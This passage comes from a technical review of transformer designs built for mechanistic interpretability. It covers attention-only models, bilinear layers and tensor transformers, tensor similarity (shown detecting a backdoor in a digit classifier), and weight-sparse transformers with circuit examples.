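| Standard, same compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.39 | 1.806 | 0.263 |
| Standard, same depth | 20 | 87.1 million | 0.72 | 1.598 | 0.470 |

At the same depth, the gap of 0.47 nats means that the attention-only model typically gave the right token about 37% less probability. But deleting the MLPs from the 20-layer standard model also removes 72% of its parameters. With the same parameter count, the gap shrinks to 0.0055 nats. That figure comes from a pair of runs that shared a random seed, so it differs slightly from the difference between the average losses. A second pair gave 0.0054. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end of training and finished 0.049 nats worse than the attention-only model. Ndubuaku and colleagues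 estimated the random variation between equivalent runs at 0.0015 nats, so the gap, though tiny, is probably real.

The comparison depended on tuning each design separately. Ndubuaku and colleagues tried a starting learning rate (the size of each training step), half that rate and double it, then extended the range until the loss got worse on both sides of the best value. This took 17 short runs of 5 billion tokens across the two designs and two training algorithms. With the algorithm they used for the main runs, the standard model's best rate was twice that of the attention-only model. If both had used the lower rate, the standard model's loss in these short runs would have been 0.008 nats higher, which is more than the final gap between the designs.

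The gap also shrank with longer training. With equal parameters, it was 0.046 nats after 5 billion tokens, 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion, in separate runs with their own schedules. The longest runs used more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, far more than is compute-optimal. Two very small models trained for that long may reach similar losses only because both are running out of capacity. A developer with a fixed budget would train a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter, and the 5-billion-token result suggests the gap could be larger in that case.

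Model size had less effect. Ndubuaku and colleagues also trained five pairs of models, starting at 6 million parameters, on 31.5 billion tokens each. The smallest attention-only model beat its partner by 0.045 nats, probably because the partner had only two layers. The gap stayed near 0.02 nats from 16 million to 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings. That is encouraging, but the largest model in the study had 87 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2.

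The attention-only model also needs about twice the compute per token of a standard model with equal parameters. Comparing every position with every earlier one takes computation but no parameters, and the attention-only model does it in 20 layers instead of four. Since the two models end with nearly the same loss, the compute multiplier is about two, though neither model was the best size for its compute budget. The ratio would rise with longer texts, because the comparisons take up a growing share of the computation, and would approach five with full attention in every layer. The standard model with equal compute can have more parameters, and its loss was 0.26 nats lower.

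### Prediction with little context

Before measuring, Ndubuaku and colleagues recorded a prediction that the attention-only model would do worst at recalling memorised answers, since earlier research had found that MLPs store facts. The prediction was wrong. After 31 billion tokens, the largest gap was 0.052 nats per token, in the questions at the beginning of each document, where the model has little earlier text to use. This was about five times the average gap, although the questions made up only 8% of the total loss.

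By 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model was slightly ahead on the reasoning and the answers, including answers to memorisation exercises, but still 0.038 nats behind on the questions. Both models had seen nearly all of these documents in training, so the figures show where the designs differ, not how well either handles new text.

The algebra partly explains this weakness. An attention head can only combine and transform vectors already in the text. With a single token as input, all the attention goes to that token, and the 20-layer model reduces to a chain of fixed matrices in which only one normalisation scale per layer varies. An MLP, by contrast, can turn on different neurons for different tokens even without context. The attention-only model therefore has trouble when a prediction must come almost entirely from the weights. Ndubuaku and colleagues describe this as a loss of recall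 from the weights, which is less precise because the model did well on the memorisation exercises.

Ordinary web text gives a model less information to use than a worked solution does. Ndubuaku and colleagues therefore predicted, before training a new pair of models on educational web pages, that the gap with equal parameters would be between 0.02 and 0.05 nats. It was 0.040, with losses of 3.013 and 2.973. This supports their account only modestly, because the range was wide, there was only one pair of runs, and the gap on synthetic text after similar training was already 0.019, just below the range. The result matters more as a reason to be cautious about the 0.006 figure, which comes from synthetic text and much longer training. The gap was about seven times as large on web text, which is closer to what most language models learn from.

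Benchmark results were mixed. On SciQ, which asks science questions and supplies a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model got 74.2% right, compared with 66.1% for the standard model with the same number of parameters. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 11.1% against 13.4%. But the 87-million-parameter standard model, which had by far the lowest loss, also scored 11.1% on LAMBADA. When both designs were trained on web pages, the attention-only model scored higher on LAMBADA and the two were level on SciQ. The other benchmarks were too hard for models this small to be informative.

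In attention-only models, the output matrices of the attention heads seem to take over work that MLPs do in standard models. Ndubuaku and colleagues tracked the stable rank of the weight matrices, which is roughly the number of directions in which a matrix has a substantial effect. The stable rank of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training, while that of the matrices that write into the residual stream kept rising for much longer. This longer rise occurred in the MLPs' output matrices in standard models and in the attention heads' output matrices in attention-only models. If stored knowledge also moves to the attention heads' output matrices, it becomes part of the OV circuits, which path expansion covers.

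### More layers, more paths

Using the MLPs' parameters for more attention layers therefore removes the MLPs with little loss of capability, but each added layer multiplies the number of paths in the path expansion by nine. The four-layer standard model has 9⁴ = 6,561 paths through its attention heads, though path expansion cannot handle its four MLPs. The 20-layer attention-only model has 9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ paths. Elhage and colleagues could ignore most paths in their two-layer model after testing them, but that result may not hold for 20 layers, and Ndubuaku and colleagues did not analyse paths.

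A compromise on depth may be possible. When Ndubuaku and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count the same, 20 layers worked best, with a loss of 2.134 nats. Eight layers gave 2.168 and 48 gave 2.175. If the eight-layer model also had eight heads per layer, it would have about 43 million paths, so accepting 0.034 nats of extra loss would have reduced the number of paths by a factor of nearly 300 billion. But 43 million paths are still too many to read one by one.

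An earlier attention-only design made the same trade for different reasons. In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) assumed that each vector inside a trained transformer consists of a signal in one of several low-dimensional subspaces, plus noise from the other subspaces. Repeated attention layers with no MLPs can reduce this noise. Each layer projects the vectors onto a subspace, compares the projections, and adds an average of the most similar ones back to the original vector. Wang and colleagues proved that if the data fit this assumption and the softmax is modified, every layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor.

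In the strict version of their design, a head uses one matrix for its queries, keys, values and output. This would make the head easier to interpret, because it can copy only the features it uses for matching, but it also lowers quality. Wang and colleagues trained several models on OpenWebText and tested them on other text. On WikiText, a strict model with 102 million parameters had a loss of 4.65 nats, compared with 4.13 for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. A strict model with 182 million parameters had a loss of 4.22.

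A version with ordinary attention heads and 122 million parameters did better. Its loss was 4.19 on WikiText and 4.42 on LAMBADA, compared with GPT-2's 4.32 on LAMBADA. On the Penn Treebank, it beat GPT-2 by 0.23 nats. Wang and colleagues conclude that MLPs contribute only marginal gains, although they found that MLPs made training faster. They list this model as having 24 layers of 14 heads, against GPT-2's 12 layers of 12, although their text describes it as GPT-2 without the MLPs. The extra layers and heads raise the number of paths through attention from about 23 trillion to 1.7 × 10²⁸. As in the later study, the small loss gap depends on matching parameter counts and making the attention-only model deeper.

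Employees of Cactus Compute conducted the controlled study. The company has a commercial interest in this comparison because it makes small models and the software to run them on phones and other devices. Memory is often scarcer than computing power on these devices, so it is natural to compare models with equal numbers of parameters. Ndubuaku's *Needle* describes the company's first model, which had 26 million parameters and no MLPs and turned requests into commands for other software. The model does not need to store many facts because its input lists the available commands.

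Its successors are no longer attention-only. Cactus Compute's *Needle 2* brought back a nonlinear step at each position, in a lighter form than a normal MLP, and added lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. In *Needle 3*, such tables hold 70.8 million of the model's 121 million parameters. Both changes give the model a way to use stored information when the context offers little, which pure attention lacked in the controlled study.

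### The choice that softmax makes

Removing MLPs from a transformer does not necessarily remove the kind of computation they perform. Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that a single attention head can exactly reproduce an MLP neuron that uses SiLU, a common activation function. SiLU multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a number between zero and one. If a head can attend only to its own position and a dummy token, and the score for its own position is higher by x, softmax gives that position a weight of exactly 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The head then outputs SiLU(x) if the value at its own position is x and the dummy token's value is zero.

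Any transformer with SiLU neurons therefore has an attention-only equivalent with an exact path expansion, but this equivalent is no easier to understand. It would also need far more attention heads. *Addendum More Efficient FFNs via Attention* gives a figure of 49,152 heads to replace one MLP in GPT-3, where a normal attention layer has 96.

The equivalence also shows how much treating an attention weight as fixed can leave out, since all of the neuron's nonlinear behaviour comes from how the weight changes with the input. If the neuron's input is 2, the head's weight is 0.88, and path expansion correctly gives the output as 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. If the input changes to −2, keeping the weight at 0.88 would give −1.76, but the weight falls to 0.12 and the true output is −0.24.

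Gradients do not reliably recover the missing explanation. When an induction head attends confidently to one position, softmax is nearly saturated, so a small change in the attention scores hardly changes the weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient-based method then gives little credit to the token that led the head there.

Ndubuaku and colleagues normalised every query and key in their deep attention-only model before comparing them. Without this step, training failed at their chosen learning rate and the loss ended above 8 nats. It was the only component whose removal had this effect. But dividing a query by its own size complicates attribution, because each part's contribution to a score then depends on all the other parts. Elhage and colleagues could write a score as a sum of separate terms because they left normalisation out of their equations. With normalised queries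 and keys, that sum is exact only if one also treats the sizes they are divided by as fixed.

The model also keeps the usual normalisation before each of its 20 layers and before the unembedding. Every path is rescaled at each layer where it enters a head, so paths through different layers are hard to compare. Fine-tuning has removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 with a small increase in loss, but GPT-2 has MLPs and does not normalise its queries and keys. Even if this worked here, softmax would remain, so some researchers replace it with a polynomial that they can multiply out along with the rest of the model.

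## Bilinear layers and tensor transformers

An attention-only transformer avoids the MLP's activation function by leaving out the MLP. A bilinear layer is a milder change that keeps the MLP but replaces the activation function with a multiplication, which ordinary algebra can expand. Researchers have since made a similar change to attention, and a model with both changes is called a tensor transformer. The name comes from tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two axes.

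### Products instead of activation functions

In the formulas below, x is the MLP's input vector, W its input matrix and P its output matrix. The activation function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A SwiGLU layer, the gated kind used in many recent models, has a second input matrix V and uses SiLU as the gate. A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the SiLU.

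| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| ReLU | P ReLU(Wx) |
| SwiGLU | P(Wx ⊙ SiLU(Vx)) |
| Bilinear | P(Wx ⊙ Vx) |

Each neuron in a bilinear layer outputs the product of two weighted sums. For example, a neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) outputs 4 × 2 = 8 at x = (3, 1). Expanding the product gives x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ − x₂². The middle terms cancel, leaving x₁² − x₂², which is 9 − 1 = 8 for this input.

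The coefficients of such an expression fit in a square table Q with one entry for each ordered pair of inputs. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, only the sum of their two coefficients matters, and replacing both with their average makes Q symmetric. In the example, Q has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A single symmetric table also describes the whole layer's effect on any chosen quantity, such as the logit of one token, because that effect is a weighted sum of the neurons' tables.

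Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number called an eigenvalue. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, scaled to length one, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues, then

output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the eigenvectors point along x₁ and x₂, so the shares are 9 and −1.

This decomposition is exact, comes from the weights alone, and holds for every input. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular, deleting the part of x that lies along one of them changes the output by exactly that eigenvector's share. If x has 512 entries, the decomposition has only 512 terms, one per eigenvector, compared with 131,328 pairs of entries, counting squares. However, each output has its own Q and therefore its own eigenvectors.

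What the decomposition does not do is divide credit between individual inputs. For the plain product x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the decomposition is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the shares are 12.25 and −0.25, which add up to 12. Both belong to directions that mix the two inputs, so the credit still goes to the pair, not to x₁ or x₂ alone.

A purely bilinear layer also gives the same output for x and −x, and it can't represent a weighted sum of its inputs. Appending a constant 1 to the input vector fixes both problems, because products with the constant are linear terms.

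### Sharkey's proposal

Sharkey's *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) makes the case for using these layers in interpretability. One can describe any MLP's neurons as multiplying Wx, entry by entry, by a second vector. With ReLU, the second vector has a one for each active neuron and a zero for each inactive one. But one has to run the layer to find out which neurons are active, so the description explains nothing. In a bilinear layer, the second vector is Vx, a linear function of the input that one can read from the weights.

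Sharkey used this to extend path expansion to a one-layer transformer with an MLP. If the layer has 12 attention heads, the MLP's input is a sum of 13 parts, one directly from the current token and one from each head. A bilinear MLP multiplies this sum by itself, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms, or 91 after merging duplicates. Each term describes how two pieces of information interact, such as the current token and information a head copied from earlier in the text. Getting the attention weights still requires running the model, and the equations leave out normalisation.

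### Reading image classifiers from their weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tried the method on trained networks in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They first used a network with a single bilinear layer, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. For each digit, they computed Q from the weights and displayed the eigenvectors of Q as images.

Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Negative eigenvectors respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, a preliminary version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and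 lost less than 1% in accuracy.

The top eigenvectors were also stable across networks trained from different random starts, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. This stability compares well with that of SAEs.

A public challenge had asked researchers to work out how a network labelled MNIST images. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. With the answer already known, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one dominant eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the hidden picture. A single eigenvector is enough because the picture and its negative give projections of opposite sign, and squaring makes both positive. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, which was not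 bilinear.

The weights also revealed weaknesses. When the network was trained without noise added to the images, some eigenvectors concentrated on pixels near the edge that are almost never part of a digit. Pearce and colleagues used such eigenvectors to construct adversarial masks, faint patterns that make the network misread an image, without running the network or searching by trial and error. A mask for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and it pushed the answers towards 3. In the network trained without noise, a mask confined to the rarely used edge pixels was enough to cause misreadings.

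### Reading language models

A one-layer digit classifier has ten obvious outputs to explain, one for each digit, but the choice is much less clear in the middle of a deep language model. There, Pearce and colleagues used the features of SAEs trained on the MLPs' inputs and outputs.

Their main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature in its fourth layer becomes active at words such as "not" and "never" and raises the logits of positive words such as "good" and "safe". In the table of interactions, features that promote negative words interact strongly with features for negation, but neither group has much effect alone. The layer computes something like a logical AND, shifting the prediction from a negative word to a positive one when the model was already favouring a negative word and the latest word is "not".

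Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, following the pattern of the product x₁x₂. A sentiment feature by itself activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. Together with a negation feature, it mainly activates the positive one. When the output feature was active, the two eigenvectors' combined contribution correlated with its true activation at 0.76. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit because it made a good example.

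They also took a broader sample of features from this model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector's contribution correlated with the feature's activation at about 0.65 on average, and with two eigenvectors the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These figures exclude inputs on which the feature was inactive, where the match was generally worse. A correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained.

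The result also depends on the SAE. When Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer for longer, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the usual measures of SAE quality hardly changed. So although the bilinear layer is exact, the account of what it does in a language model is approximate, both because it drops most of the eigenvectors and because SAE features do not fully reproduce the vectors they describe.

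One can analyse a one-layer transformer without an SAE, because everything in it can be traced back to tokens. *Weight-based Decomposition* examined one such model, which had no normalisation layers, since leaving them out had not affected its loss. In one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights for predicting a quotation mark involved a verb of speech followed by a comma or colon, as in "shouted,". The eigenvectors were harder to interpret. For the word "swim", one eigenvector responded to aquatic animals, but the most important positive eigenvector responded both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, probably because "swim" also begins "swimsuit".

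### What the layer costs

Pearce and colleagues compared activation functions in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters. After training on the same amount of text, the loss was 1.337 nats with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear one. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 and 1.336, because the bilinear model ran faster.

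The equal-time result is the weaker of the two. Leaving out SiLU saves very little arithmetic, so the speed difference comes mostly from how the software handles the extra step. Pearce and colleagues accept that better software could change it. If compute is measured in operations instead of time, the compute multiplier is probably close to 1.06.

A developer may be able to convert a trained model to bilinear layers instead of training one from scratch. SwiGLU layers use SiLU, which is the function x/(1 + e^(−βx)) with β = 1. At β = 0 the function becomes x/2, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used this to convert TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. After 105 million tokens of further training, the loss was the same whether they had lowered β gradually or set it to zero at once. By contrast, removing all of GPT-2's LayerNorms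 at once had ruined that model. The table shows the losses on unseen web text.

| Model | Further training (tokens) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | none | 2.559 |
| SwiGLU kept | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Converted to bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Converted to bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The converted model should be compared with the second row, since the original model had not been adapted to this kind of text. The converted model ended 0.06 nats behind, after nearly five times as much further training, but it was still improving when the SwiGLU model had stopped. A later run by Pearce and colleagues, with 400 million tokens, left a gap of about 0.05 nats. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small raised its loss by roughly the same amount. For scale, 500 million tokens is less than 0.02% of TinyLlama's original training.

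Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn that the conversion may change a model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways. They therefore recommend using the bilinear model itself rather than treating it as a guide to the original. The converted TinyLlama also keeps its softmax attention and normalisation.

### Attention without softmax

In bilinear attention, each head has two sets of queries and keys. It computes two scores for each pair of positions and multiplies them to get the attention weight:

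weight = (q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂)

The head does not apply a softmax, so its attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. As in standard attention, it multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The two queries, two keys and one value are linear functions of the vectors in the stream, so the head's output is a polynomial of degree five, a sum of products of five entries from those vectors.

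This removes the main gap in path expansion, which relies on attention weights recorded from a run. The polynomial already includes the computation that determines where the head attends. In an induction head, the earlier token that guides attention to the right place would appear in the same products as the token the head copies, though it would share credit with everything else in those products.

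Multiplication is worse than softmax at singling out one position. If two positions have scores of 10 and 5, softmax gives the first 99.3% of the attention. Squaring the scores gives 100 and 25, so the first receives only four times as much weight as the second.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models with about 500 million parameters on web text and compared how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0 nats. The models combined either SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with either softmax or bilinear attention. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. Bilinear attention required slightly more training, and the model with both bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of data than the one with neither.

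Riggs's own estimate is much less precise than that figure, from 15% worse than softmax attention to 10% better. There are several reasons for caution:

- **Parameters.** The second set of queries and keys gave the bilinear-attention models about 10% more parameters. Riggs tried a rival design with a similar doubling as a fairer baseline, but it performed so badly that a bug or poor settings may have been to blame.
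- **Speed.** Softmax attention ran much faster because it used a specially optimised program for graphics chips, called a kernel. Riggs did not write one for bilinear attention and assumed equal speed per step.
- **Tuning.** In a first round of experiments at the size of GPT-2 Small, the tensor models did much worse. The training code had been heavily tuned for softmax models of that size, and Riggs thinks this is why, not that the design improves with scale.

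The last explanation is plausible but untested. The small-model results could also mean that bilinear attention is harder to train. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a sweep of settings for each design, like the one in the controlled study of attention-only models. The whole project cost about $500 in computing, so the 4% figure suggests only that the penalty isn't enormous.

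On very long texts, bilinear attention might even take less compute. Multiplying two score tables entry by entry gives the same result as computing a single table with longer queries and keys. Each longer query contains every product of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂, so it has d² entries if the original queries have d. The longer keys are built the same way. Without softmax, a head can combine the keys with the values first and never build the full score table. For a text of n tokens, the work then grows with n × d³ instead of n² × d, which is less when n exceeds d². For d = 128, that is above 16,384 tokens.

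But d² also limits what the head can express. With softmax, the attention weights of n positions can form n independent patterns, while in bilinear attention every position's pattern is a combination of at most d² basic ones (a rank limit). For d = 128, this limit starts to matter at 16,384 tokens, which is also where the faster method starts to save time.

### Comparing whole models

If every step in a model is a polynomial, so is the model as a whole, and any polynomial has exactly one symmetric table of coefficients. This makes it possible to ask whether two networks compute the same function without testing them on data. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, developed a measure for this, named tensor similarity. If A and B are the two models' tables, then

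similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ multiplies matching coefficients and adds up the results, and ‖A‖ is the size of A measured the same way. A score of 1 means that the models compute the same function, apart from a positive constant factor.

For example, one neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) has different weights from two neurons that compute x₁ × x₁ and −x₂ × x₂. Their tables are identical, so they score 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a version that also weights the coefficients so that the score reflects how well the models' outputs agree on average over normally distributed random inputs.

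For a deep model, the full table would be far too large to store, so the algorithm works up from the input one layer at a time and keeps only a small matrix that compares the two models' hidden directions at that layer.

The clearest demonstration involved a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer network to read house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond on 10% of the images, all labelled as 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. They then compared versions of the network saved before and after the change. The figures below show how much more similar two versions were when they came from the same period.

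| Measure | Separation of before and after |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, coefficients for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected a change that was barely detectable from outputs on ordinary test images. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but this required already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity still needed a clean earlier version of the network for comparison, which someone examining a suspicious model may not have.

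In other experiments, when a network forgot the digit 9 after training without it, the measure correctly traced the change to the coefficients for that digit. In a network learning modular arithmetic, it showed that the weights were still reorganising after the network had begun to answer perfectly. In a small language model with two layers of bilinear attention and no MLPs, it revealed sharp transitions during training that other measures did not clearly separate. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at finding the components responsible.

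For deeper models, making the whole table symmetric would require writing it out, so the algorithm makes each layer symmetric separately. As a result, the similarity score can be too low when two networks compute the same polynomial in different ways. For example, one network might compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂² for every input, but the algorithm gives them a similarity of zero. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two deep models differ, though a score of 1 still proves that they agree.

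The random inputs are another simplification. In tests on nine types of artificial data, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of outputs on eight. The correlation fell to 0.61 on the ninth, where one input was always −10 and many of the weights never affected the answer. Text is also very different from random numbers. A measure that covers every possible input can catch a hidden trigger, but it will also count differences that would never appear on real text.

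### Deeper models

The eigenvector decomposition is compact for one layer, but each further bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so L layers can contain products of up to 2^L inputs. With 512 inputs and a constant, one layer has about 132,000 possible terms for each output, two layers have about 2.9 billion, and three have about 10¹⁷. Bilinear attention multiplies the degree by five. In a full tensor transformer, each layer combines attention with an MLP and multiplies the degree by ten, so 12 layers could reach a degree of a trillion.

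Eigenvectors don't avoid this growth. To decompose a two-layer network, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg treated each eigenvector of the second layer as an output of the first and decomposed it again. With 300 eigenvectors per table, this gives up to 90,000 eigenvectors for each digit. For 12 layers of width 512, it would give about 3 × 10³². They concluded that the method was unlikely to scale to large models without improvements. The eigenvectors' contributions also stop being separate. If two first-layer eigenvectors contribute a and b to the same second-layer one, squaring their sum gives a² + 2ab + b², and the 2ab term again depends on both.

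Supporters of tensor transformers have two answers, one of which is that nobody needs to write out the polynomial. In the discussion of the 500-million-parameter models, Riggs agrees that expanding a tensor transformer term by term would fail because the number of terms explodes. But its structure makes it possible to calculate some properties of the whole network layer by layer, as tensor similarity does. This answers the objection for comparing models, but explaining a particular output still requires choosing a manageable number of terms.

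The other answer is that trained networks use only a small part of what the algebra allows. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three bilinear layers trained to read house numbers. After ranking the hidden directions by their importance to the entire network, the researchers could remove about 70% of them with no loss of accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. By one measure, the connections between layers effectively used 2 to 13 dimensions when the whole network was analysed, compared with 83 to 229 when each layer was analysed separately.

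In the first two layers, products with the constant made up about 90% of the interactions by size. Those layers were therefore nearly linear, and Dooms and colleagues could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to recognisable digits. However, the task hardly needed the extra layers, since one layer reached 83.8% accuracy and three reached 85.4%. A language model that relied on its depth might not simplify in the same way, and they expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

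With one to four layers, the networks were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. At three layers, this meant about 15% more errors, though Dooms and colleagues describe the gap as near parity.

Normalisation also remains an obstacle, because dividing by the size of a vector is not a polynomial operation. Bilinear layers reduce the problem, because dividing x by s divides every eigenvector's contribution by s², so their proportions within the layer stay exact. But removing part of x still changes s, which is also a problem in direct logit attribution.

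Researchers have handled normalisation in different ways. Dooms and colleagues divided by an average over many images, which becomes a constant after training. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalised their language model only once, before the unembedding, using a scale taken from the text's first token. The 500-million-parameter models kept RMSNorm and also normalised queries and keys. Riggs says that RMSNorm can be treated as part of a tensor network, and promises an explanation, but concedes that the normalised queries and keys cannot. The 4% figure therefore comes from models that are not fully polynomial. The language model closest to being fully polynomial has 2.9 million parameters and no MLPs.

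Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that tensor models would be worth studying even if they never matched standard ones, because they are complex enough to be interesting and simple enough to analyze exactly. Riggs suggests using them for narrow tasks where reliability matters more than general ability, such as driving a car. Both arguments assume that researchers will learn to interpret the components they get by decomposing a model, which is still uncertain. Pearce and colleagues point out that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning. Eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, while a model's features often overlap, so one feature may be spread over several eigenvectors and one eigenvector may mix several features. Each eigenvector can also have nonzero weights on every entry of the input vector, which leaves hundreds of numbers to interpret even when only one or two eigenvectors matter.

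## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Exact sums are also easier to read when they have fewer terms. In their weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues kept softmax and the MLP's activation function but forced nearly all the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

Setting almost all weights to zero also removes most of the places where interference weights, the unwanted connections that come with superposition, could occur. In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls this the method's big advantage and calls the expense of training its "terrible cost".

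### Training with a limit on nonzero weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, or channels. A model of that size has about 400 million weights. The training data is Python code generated by two GPT-4 models, in one set of 10 billion tokens and another of 25 billion.

After each batch of code, a standard optimiser adjusts all the weights, including those at zero. The training program then keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those largest in absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough to keep.

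The model starts with all its weights, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual approach made training much more successful. They also let each neuron keep at least four nonzero weights, since neurons with fewer tend to stop working.

Activations are restricted less than weights. Whenever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back, the model keeps only the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero. It uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would turn zeros into other numbers.

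One component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, stays dense. It adds directly to the logits based only on the current token, like the direct path in an attention-only transformer. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has 4.2 million entries, about ten times the 400,000 nonzero weights left in an eight-layer model when only 1 in 1,000 can be nonzero. But each entry has an obvious meaning, and the table stores which tokens commonly follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to.

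### From a network to a circuit

Gao and colleagues treat the model as a graph. A node is a single neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

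They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string. In another, it has to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True".

To find the circuit for a task, they attach an on/off switch, or mask, to every node and train the switches while keeping the weights fixed. Training minimises the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. An on/off switch has no useful slope for training to follow, so they use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training data (mean ablation), so it carries no information about the current text.

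Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Good results depend heavily on the settings, so they ran the procedure 256 times for each combination of model and task.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It ends the string with a single or double quote, whichever opened it.

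Two neurons in the first MLP read the embedding of the opening token. One neuron is positive for both kinds of quote, so it marks where the string starts. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer uses the marker as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the final token is always roughly the same positive number, so it attends most to the position with the largest key. For example, if the query is 1 and the key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens, softmax gives the opening quote 99.3% of the attention. The head copies the quote type to the final position, where a positive value raises the logit of a closing double quote and a negative value raises the logit of a closing single quote.

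The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Because there are so few connections to check, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit from the weights without first choosing a task.

### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. The circuit works as follows:

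1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, and a head in layer 2 adds these up to detect opening brackets.
2. That head's query is nearly zero, so it attends about equally to every token. Its output is the average of the bracket detector over the text so far, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the head raises the logit of the double bracket.

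Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, one bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But after 40 tokens, two brackets give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket after 10 tokens.

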